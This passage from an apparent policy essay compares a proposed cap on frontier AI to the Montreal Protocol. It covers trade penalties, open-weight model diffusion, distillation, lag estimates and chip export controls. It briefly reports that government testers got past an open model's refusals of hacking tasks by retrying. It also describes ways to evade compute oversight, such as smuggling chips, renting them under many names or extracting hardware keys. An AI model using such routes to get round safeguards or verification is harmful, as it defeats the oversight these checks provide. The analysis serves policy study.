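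A minimum-participation clause can get the group past this tipping point. Suppose the cap and the penalties both take effect once six developers have signed. The other four then join as well, and everyone gets 13. Developers no longer gain by waiting for others to sign, as they did under the earlier clause that required seven, because those that wait end up joining anyway. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, interpret the Montreal Protocol's entry threshold as chosen to lie beyond the tipping point. They also cite an earlier version of Wagner (2016), *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, which found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction.

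Penalties alone can force a developer into an agreement that harms it. Suppose one of the ten values each developer's restraint at only 0.5. If the other nine have joined, it gets −4.5 by staying out and −2 by joining, so it joins, although it would have had 0 if nobody had proposed a cap. A payment of 2 would bring it back to 0, and the other nine, who get 13 each, can easily afford it. Barrett gives a similar account of the protocol, in which money from the Fund left developing countries that joined no worse off than before the treaty, while the trade ban made those that stayed out worse off.

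A threat to stop trading works only if others believe it, and they may doubt it because an embargo usually hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was believable because members feared leakage. If they cut production while trading freely, factories would move to non-member countries and sell CFCs back to them. A trade ban would prevent that, so members had their own reasons to apply it. According to Barrett, they never had to apply it because the threat was enough.

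### Would the main producers have acted anyway?

Other economists doubt that the treaty changed much at first. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested whether the cuts in CFC emissions of the late 1980s looked like cooperation, and found them consistent with each country acting in its own interest, given what the others did. Their earlier working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, reported that national income and two measures of preferences explained most of the differences between countries.

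The United States had good reason to act alone. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that making the protocol's cuts would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run, and that the benefits to Americans would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part. In terms of the ten-developer example, the United States resembled a developer that gains from its own restraint whatever the others do.

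Substitutes also kept the costs low. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists their availability among the reasons ozone was an easier problem than it looks, along with strong scientific agreement and a danger that the public could understand. Barrett accepts much of this and adds that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. The treaty created a market for those replacements as it closed the market for CFCs.

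The statistical evidence for unilateral action is in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures behind the 1997 result were estimates that overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that these were the only data governments had to respond to at the time. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied which countries ratified the protocol and concluded that free riding was not a motive for staying out.

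These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different countries and years. Murdoch and Sandler studied cuts made before the import ban took effect in 1990, mostly by rich countries that used a lot of CFCs. Their result does little to explain why China joined in 1991 or why a hundred smaller countries followed. It seems that self-interest and cheap substitutes produced the first large group of members, and that the trade measures and the Fund then brought in the rest.

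The ten-developer example also needs both willing developers and penalties. If three of the ten would keep the cap for their own sake, and each signatory imposes a loss of 2 on outsiders, those three are enough to bring in the other seven. The penalties never start without those three, and participation stops at seven developers if there are no penalties, as in the section on free riding.

### Climate clubs

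Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out what a similar penalty might achieve for carbon dioxide. Club members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum, such as $25 a ton, and charge a uniform tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose is to make countries join. A duty based on carbon content would miss most emissions. Coal-fired electricity, for example, is a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its power.

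Nordhaus used a model with 15 regions and estimates of their trade, emissions and costs. If the United States stayed out of a club with a $25 carbon price, it would emit about 800 million tons more a year and do $16 billion of damage to other countries. A 2% tariff imposed by all the other regions would cost the United States $10 billion. Added up over all 15 regions, staying out would do $124 billion of damage to others, and being the only region outside would cost $102 billion, so the penalty was roughly in proportion to the harm. Without penalties, only coalitions with minimal emissions cuts were stable. With low tariffs, participation was high for carbon prices up to about $50 a ton.

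These tariffs act on trade, which is separate from the climate problem. If members punished a defector by increasing their own emissions, they would also harm themselves, just as developers would if they responded to a breach by exceeding the cap. A small tariff, by contrast, can benefit the country that imposes it, and it falls only on the outsider.

Penalties stop working when members have to give up too much. In the ten-developer example, suppose each developer gives up 12 by keeping the cap, instead of 7. If all ten join, each gets 8, but one that leaves gets 9 even after the other nine punish it. Developers may believe that the first company to build a much more capable system will earn far more than any trade penalty could take away, and in that case a stricter cap needs much harsher penalties.

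Nordhaus also assumes that countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg find such a promise hard to believe. If each outsider in the ten-developer example retaliates by imposing a loss of 1 on every signatory, the break-even point rises from five members to seven. Full membership is still stable but harder to reach. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiments, groups did better when penalties applied only after enough players had voted for them than when any single player could start them. Under the voting rule, players tried to link trade to the public good less often, but their attempts were more likely to succeed.

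Payments can also make an agreement unstable. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 from cooperating and share it equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but any new division can be upset in the same way. The Multilateral Fund limited this bargaining by paying only agreed extra costs and dividing the bill according to the scale countries already used for UN contributions.

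A club might also ask less of some members. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, models a first tier made up of the United States and the European Union, while other countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In the model, emission cuts are four and a half times as large as they would be without coordination. An AI agreement could similarly ask leading members to accept burdensome inspections and others only to report their largest training runs.

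### The CFC-11 breach

The trade ban could not address the most serious known breach of the protocol in recent years, because it happened inside a member state. Nearly all production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, was supposed to have ended by 2010. Old foam and equipment would keep leaking it, but less each year. In May 2018, scientists led by the American government's atmospheric laboratory reported that the concentration of CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or a quarter, and concluded that new production was the likely cause. Differences between the northern and southern hemispheres suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

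Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In May 2019 another team published measurements from stations on islands in South Korea and Japan. The team traced the winds that had carried the gas there and found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody could locate the rest, partly because much of the world's industry was too far from any monitoring station.

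Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase.

Countries' reports to the treaty secretariat had shown none of this production. Independent scientists found it because the gas mixes into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Their evidence was good enough to identify the region, but the breach had gone on for about five years before anyone announced it, and finding the source took another year. Ozone recovers over decades, so the delay did limited harm. Five years is a very long time for AI, since OpenAI's models went from GPT-3.5 to groundbreaking mathematics in about four years.

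Universal membership also shifts enforcement from non-members to violators inside member states. The offenders in China appear to have been private companies breaking Chinese law, so the remedy depended on the Chinese government's willingness to police them. A trade ban against China would have punished many companies that had done nothing wrong. If every state joined an AI cap, the main danger would likewise come from companies and government programs inside member states, and other members would depend on the host government to stop them.

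### How AI differs from CFCs

Both industries have a few large, leading producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and fewer than a dozen companies train the most capable AI models. But the illegal foam trade shows that small producers can enter once a technology is old and simple, and the cost of reproducing AI methods falls much faster than the cost of reproducing chemical ones.

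The greatest difference between CFCs and AI capability is the availability of substitutes. Refrigerator buyers don't care which gas keeps their food cold, so manufacturers could replace CFCs and sell the same product. AI companies' customers pay for capability, which is what the cap limits. The nearest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be a way of making equally capable systems safe. Pachocki's proposal creates some incentive to find one, because it allows developers to pass each limit once they can monitor the next generation of models. A fund for safety research that all members could use might help too. But chemical companies had promising replacements within a few years, while nobody can guarantee results from safety research by a given date.

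The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes how members of the protocol report their production of the chemicals and license their trade in them. Air samples provide a check on those reports, but AI training can't be checked this way. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data center, but not whether it is training a model above the ceiling or serving customers with one below it. A company can also use a finished model internally for months without revealing it.

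Copying weakens a ban on trade in models even more. Every ton of CFCs had to be manufactured, so cutting off supplies left an outsider with less each year. After a single leak or public posting of a model, outsiders can run as many copies as their hardware allows. A ban could still keep an outsider's products out of members' markets, which would hurt a company that sells mostly to those markets. It would have little effect on a military laboratory, which doesn't depend on foreign sales any more than China's foam makers did.

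The most promising thing to withhold is therefore something outsiders need and cannot copy. Advanced chips come closest, and export controls already restrict them. Members of the Montreal Protocol could use Article 4 to exclude outsiders because they made most of the world's CFCs and bought many of the goods containing them. A group of AI signatories would need similar control over chips or customers. If China and the United States were on opposite sides, each could retaliate against the other, and whichever stayed outside would be large enough to build its own supply.

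Some of the protocol's provisions would transfer more easily. A developer that refused to sign but let inspectors confirm that it was under the ceiling could keep its access to chips, just as non-members that complied with the protocol kept their right to trade. If the agreement set a series of limits, a signatory that rejected the latest one could lose its privileges for the hardware that limit covers. A cap also has a built-in grace period, because developers far below the ceiling can keep improving until they reach it. But the delay that Article 5 gave developing countries ended after a fixed period, and they then had to make cuts of their own. Followers under an AI cap would have to stop only at the ceiling, and by then they would have caught up with the leaders.

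## Open-weight models and the spread of capability to outsiders

Much of what leading developers know reaches others within months, so developers outside a cap would not have to rediscover it all. It spreads fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, which are its trained parameters.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that sells access to a model runs it on its own computers, so it can block dangerous requests, ban accounts, fix safeguards when someone gets around them, and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights. Users can then copy the model, share it and run it on private systems that nobody monitors.

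A publisher can still train its model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks simply by trying again a few times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

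Some publishers try to give defenders a head start. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai let only selected security partners test its new model, GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. In October, researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

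Anyone can also train a published model further, so its capability can rise after release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, which it had published less than two months earlier under a license that permits modification. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote. A cap on pretraining loss would not have distinguished the two models. Another developer with similar skill, training tasks and computing power could have made much the same improvement without asking Z.ai. A cap that allows open releases would therefore need a lower limit for published models than for closed ones, to leave room for improvements others could make.

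Many people modify open models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Hugging Face, the main model-sharing website, counts more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which covers an earlier Hugging Face report, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. These figures overstate the number of capable developers, because many adaptations only compress a model or convert it for a particular chip. About 86% of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads.

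### Who publishes the strongest weights

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models with 337. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, published two days earlier, with 323. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Other Chinese publishers of open weights include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Tencent. In the United States, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also published weights.

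Companies change their minds about openness. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay in July 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, Epoch AI listed it as available only through Meta's own service. Meta later published a version called Muse Spark Open. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. Baidu switched from closed to open weights with ERNIE 4.5, after DeepSeek's success with open weights.

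The gap between open and closed models therefore depends partly on a few companies' business decisions. If Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their model weights, the best open model would soon be much further behind the best closed one, but both companies would still be just as able to build a model above a capability ceiling.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) describes licenses that set conditions on the use of published weights. The licenses for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require larger companies to make a separate agreement if they host the model for customers. A license could also forbid training a model past an agreed ceiling. But courts have not tested many of these terms, and a developer working in secret would have little reason to obey them.

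### How followers learn from leaders

The companies that publish open-weight models acquire their capability with much less computing power than the leaders use. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers need less partly because they can use methods that leaders have already found.

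Companies can learn some methods from published papers and others from competitors' products. Knowing that an approach works also helps, because a company can commit staff to it without worrying that it is a dead end. After OpenAI introduced o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors had their own versions within months. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came fairly close to matching it within seven months. The team's system scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and needed roughly half the computing power.

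SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, thinks this copying makes the gap widen and narrow in cycles. A leading company pulls ahead with a new approach, then others work out what it did and catch up. SemiAnalysis counts three such cycles, based first on larger training runs, then on reasoning, and most recently on agents that carry out long tasks. A measurement would therefore overstate the usual gap if taken just after a breakthrough and understate it if taken late in a cycle.

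Epoch AI doubts that copied methods alone can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. A follower that learned a leader's whole method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they still have to work out a lot for themselves. Leaders can copy followers too, most easily when the followers publish their weights.

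Employees also carry knowledge in both directions when they change jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so the leaders probably gain from much of this movement. Suppliers spread knowledge too. *GLM-5.3*, a post in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that American companies have been selling training data to Chinese developers. Some of it may consist of the same practice environments that American companies use for reinforcement learning.

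Theft could pass on a whole model at once. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a copy online. Such a leak turns a closed model into an open one without the owner's consent. No one knows how much capability spreads through theft, because some victims never notice it and others have reasons to keep quiet.

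Better hardware helps even a follower that learns nothing from the leaders. Each new generation of chips does more calculations for the same money, so others can eventually afford a training run that once only the richest companies could. Better training data and model designs also reduce the number of calculations needed.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In the original meaning of the term, the developer's model also learns the probabilities that the stronger model gave to every possible next token, but a competitor that buys access to a closed model usually gets only the finished text.

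Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which would be about 100 billion tokens if each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long. Far less can be enough. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1, its own reasoning model, into smaller models, some of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI lists their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

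| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on AIME and GPQA, so how effective distillation appears depends on the test.

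Epoch AI calls the evidence on how much distillation helps ability across many subjects "patchy". Olmo 3, for example, matched or beat the best open models of its size on several tests with one-sixth as much training data. Distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had three-tenths.

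People who follow the Chinese companies closely disagree about how important distillation is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The newsletter Interconnects argues that it is not the main factor, because GLM-5.3 improved mostly through reinforcement learning, and a company cannot copy the tasks and infrastructure for that from the answers of a competitor's model. It also mentions a recent paper on simple ways to extract the hidden reasoning of leading models, and Chinese companies could use these methods on a large scale.

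Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic. The news site The Decoder suggests that this might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at other work, but the result would be the same if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking.

Nobody has measured how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Measuring it would require access to their training data, or two otherwise identical models, one trained with a competitor's outputs and one without. Cutting off access to those outputs would also help show how much they contribute, but TNW (2026), another news site, reports that Amodei acknowledged that the companies whose models are being distilled often can't identify the accounts involved until substantial distillation has taken place.

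The answer matters for a cap because distillation depends on leaders continuing to sell access to better models. Distillation mainly helps followers approach the leaders' level, and Epoch AI thinks followers could pass the leaders only by making their own discoveries.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by scoring both on a common scale, taking the best open model on a given day, and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached the same score. Most use an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) instead uses the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The October 2025 figure below comes from Epoch AI.

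| Estimate | Basis | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Index of general ability, from January 2023 | About 3 months, or 7 index points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same index, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
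| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It plotted the best score over time for each group and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. Because the scores are imprecise, it counted an open model as having caught up when the remaining difference was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126, about 14 months after GPT-4 appeared. The gap disappeared at one point in 2024, when Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as the best closed model.

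In May 2026, Epoch AI measured, for each day of the year so far, how long it had been since the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open one. The average lag was four months, or six if an open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The increase from an earlier estimate of three months is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four months lies within the earlier estimate's confidence interval and the method had changed.

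A lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open model in the 29 days since. It will keep growing until somebody does.

The lag of open models varies by skill. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5, which was also released in June 2026, in a test of designing web pages. Open models trail by about seven months at interpreting photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since leaders passed the followers' present level, from a forward-looking gap, the time followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. For example, if leaders passed the followers' present level four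 months ago and are now 8 points ahead, followers who gain 4 points every three months will need six months to reach the leaders' present level. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, so they understate the time followers will need when leaders have recently been improving faster.

Hacking has some of the most thorough tests. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The equivalent lag for open models from the first nine months of 2025 was six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

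AISI warned that open models might not match the large improvements that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown in April 2026. The first results from Kimi K3 were mixed. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 also suggests that the leaders regained some of their lost lead.

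### Why the real lead is larger

Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and those who publish open weights seem to do so more than others. DeepSeek's V4-Pro looked about as good as the leading American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI evaluated it on tests fixed in advance, some of them not public, and found it eight months behind overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was five months behind. According to Interconnects, Z.ai's published scores are genuine, but GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of work than its American competitors.

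A larger distortion comes from models that nobody outside the company can test. Every estimate starts from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have finished it months earlier. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, tests it for three months and releases it in April. A Chinese company then finishes an equally good model in August and publishes it within days. The public lag is four months, but the American company was seven months ahead. This example is close to Lambert's description in Interconnects, in which Z.ai probably releases models within days and OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Companies also withhold some models entirely, for safety or competitive reasons.

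The open-weight lag measures how long a capability takes to become available to everyone. The strongest outsider may be closer to the leaders than this lag suggests, because developers outside the leading group can also keep models closed. Alibaba may have a better model than any it has published, and a military laboratory would publish nothing.

Small developers and individuals face a second delay, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. But smaller models with similar capability soon follow. Fast Company Middle East reported that after Z.ai published GLM-5 in February 2026, others soon compressed it into a version that could run offline. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Once a capability can run on consumer hardware, a government can no longer control who uses it,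 even by supervising every large data center.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

Kimi K3 made open weights a political issue in the United States. On its debut in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a website-building test. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Soon afterward, some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also considered sanctions against Chinese developers over distillation.

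Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies responded with a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised by a passage in which the companies defend distillation as a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. OpenAI signed the letter, although earlier that week Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it and Anthropic as sharing a more critical position. By September the government had decided against a ban, according to Mozilla.

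AISI regards some open releases as dangerous but also describes the benefits of open models. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. It can adapt the model to its work, pays only for the computing, and doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model. Some safety research is possible only with access to the weights. Lambert adds two political reasons for open release: to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology and to preserve people's freedom to use it. Some supporters also have a commercial interest, because a company that sells chips or cloud computing earns more when the models its customers run are cheap.

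Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Amodei published its position three days later. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second fear is that people will use open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but banning American businesses from using open models would not stop the people likely to try.

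Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China
- action against large-scale distillation
- mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed

The tests bear most directly on a cap, because no one can keep an open model under a ceiling after its release. Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

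Critics suspect that companies selling closed models want rules that hold back their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. Action against distillation would help Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share its interests. AISI, a government body, supports Anthropic's claim that developers can't recall open models or keep safeguards on them.

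It is harder to tell whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks they can. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Amodei expects this gap to be greatest in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The balance probably differs between fields, because defenders can use an open model to find and repair flaws in their own software but have no comparable way to protect people from a new virus.

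### Compulsory open release

Jake Gold, a software engineer, thinks more openness would slow AI down. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. Models used only internally would be exempt. Gold distrusts inspections and compute limits because the leading companies would help write the rules and could afford the lawyers to comply, while smaller competitors would struggle. Gold thinks a duty to publish leaves "nothing in it to game or dodge".

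Gold says little about how the law would slow development, but it would most likely do so by removing much of the profit from being ahead. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month while no competitor has one as good. A four-month lead brings in $1.2 billion, so the model is worth building. If every competitor can offer the same model from the first day, its price falls towards the cost of running it, and the developer may never recover the $1 billion. Investors would then have less reason to fund the next model.

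Releasing a model's weights does not remove all the profit, however. Z.ai publishes its weights and has reportedly reached annualized revenue of $1 billion, partly by installing models on customers' own systems. Developers could also earn money from license terms like Kimi K3's, which require large hosting companies to negotiate, and Gold's proposal doesn't rule out such terms. Governments that want AI for military reasons would keep funding it even if it made no profit.

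The exemption for internal models weakens the proposal further. A company could keep its strongest model for its own research and sell access only to a weaker one. The leaders already use models internally for months before releasing them, and Gold's law would give them a reason to wait longer. Every follower would receive the best public model on the day it came out. Even if leaders spent less on new models, far more developers could start training from just below the ceiling.

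## Chips, small developers and distributed training outside an agreement

Signatories to a cap can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, though they cannot recall a published model or a method outsiders already know. An outsider needs chips to train a model past the ceiling, and also to run a capable model it got for free. Chips, like CFCs, have to be manufactured, so a chip embargo could have some of the same effect as the ozone treaty's trade ban.

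### Who makes and owns the chips

A few companies dominate each stage of AI chip production. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Server makers such as Supermicro then build the chips into computers for data centers.

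Signatories could restrict sales at any of these stages. They could limit what an outsider can buy by refusing to sell it finished chips, or what it can make by refusing to sell it lithography machines or memory. A handful of governments could do both if they agreed.

Ownership of finished chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting chips that China made itself. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

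The companies that own AI chips often rent them to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Most of the world's AI computing power probably serves customers other than the leading developers. Rules for a few large owners could therefore reach many developers that would never sign a cap. But the same concentration of ownership leaves a large stock of chips that a holdout could try to rent.

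### Licenses, location checks and customer checks

The United States already restricts chip exports for its own reasons. Since 2022 exporters have needed a license to sell the highest-performance chips abroad, and the government refuses licenses for China by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. In January 2026 officials began to consider applications case by case for chips below set limits on processing power and memory speed, Forkast reports. Nvidia's H200 falls below the memory limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second, but the newer B300, at 8,000, exceeds it. Sellers must also meet six conditions, including an independent laboratory review and a cap on shipments.

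*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version. National agencies would judge each application by the chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the number of chips, and would check deliveries against a registry. States would agree on common lists, as they do for military and dual-use goods under the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. Wassenaar's members, which include Russia, decide by consensus, so copying its procedure would give every member a veto over the lists.

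A license determines where a chip may go, and a location check tests whether it is still there. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key built into the hardware. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the chip must be less than 750 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, could not reply in under 17 milliseconds, and adding a delay would only make it look more distant. An owner can still try to extract the key or disconnect the chip, so sellers would have to investigate every chip that stopped replying.

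Location checks don't detect a foreign customer who rents a chip and leaves it where it is. To detect that, cloud companies would have to find out who their large customers are and how much computing power each one uses. If the cap were 10^26 operations, a run of that size would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, running at 30% of their rated speed. A cloud company could easily notice a customer renting that many chips. A customer that rented 1,000 chips from each of twenty companies under different names would be harder to notice, so the companies would have to compare records.

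These checks are easier to run inside one country than between rivals. A national regulator can order a company to hand over its records, while treaty inspectors may have to rely on data from the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the two situations separately because domestic regulators and treaty inspectors need substantially different things from the hardware.

### Smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips

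On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Huang had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that Nvidia put on a no-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone.

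In the most detailed estimate available, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure, the median, is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

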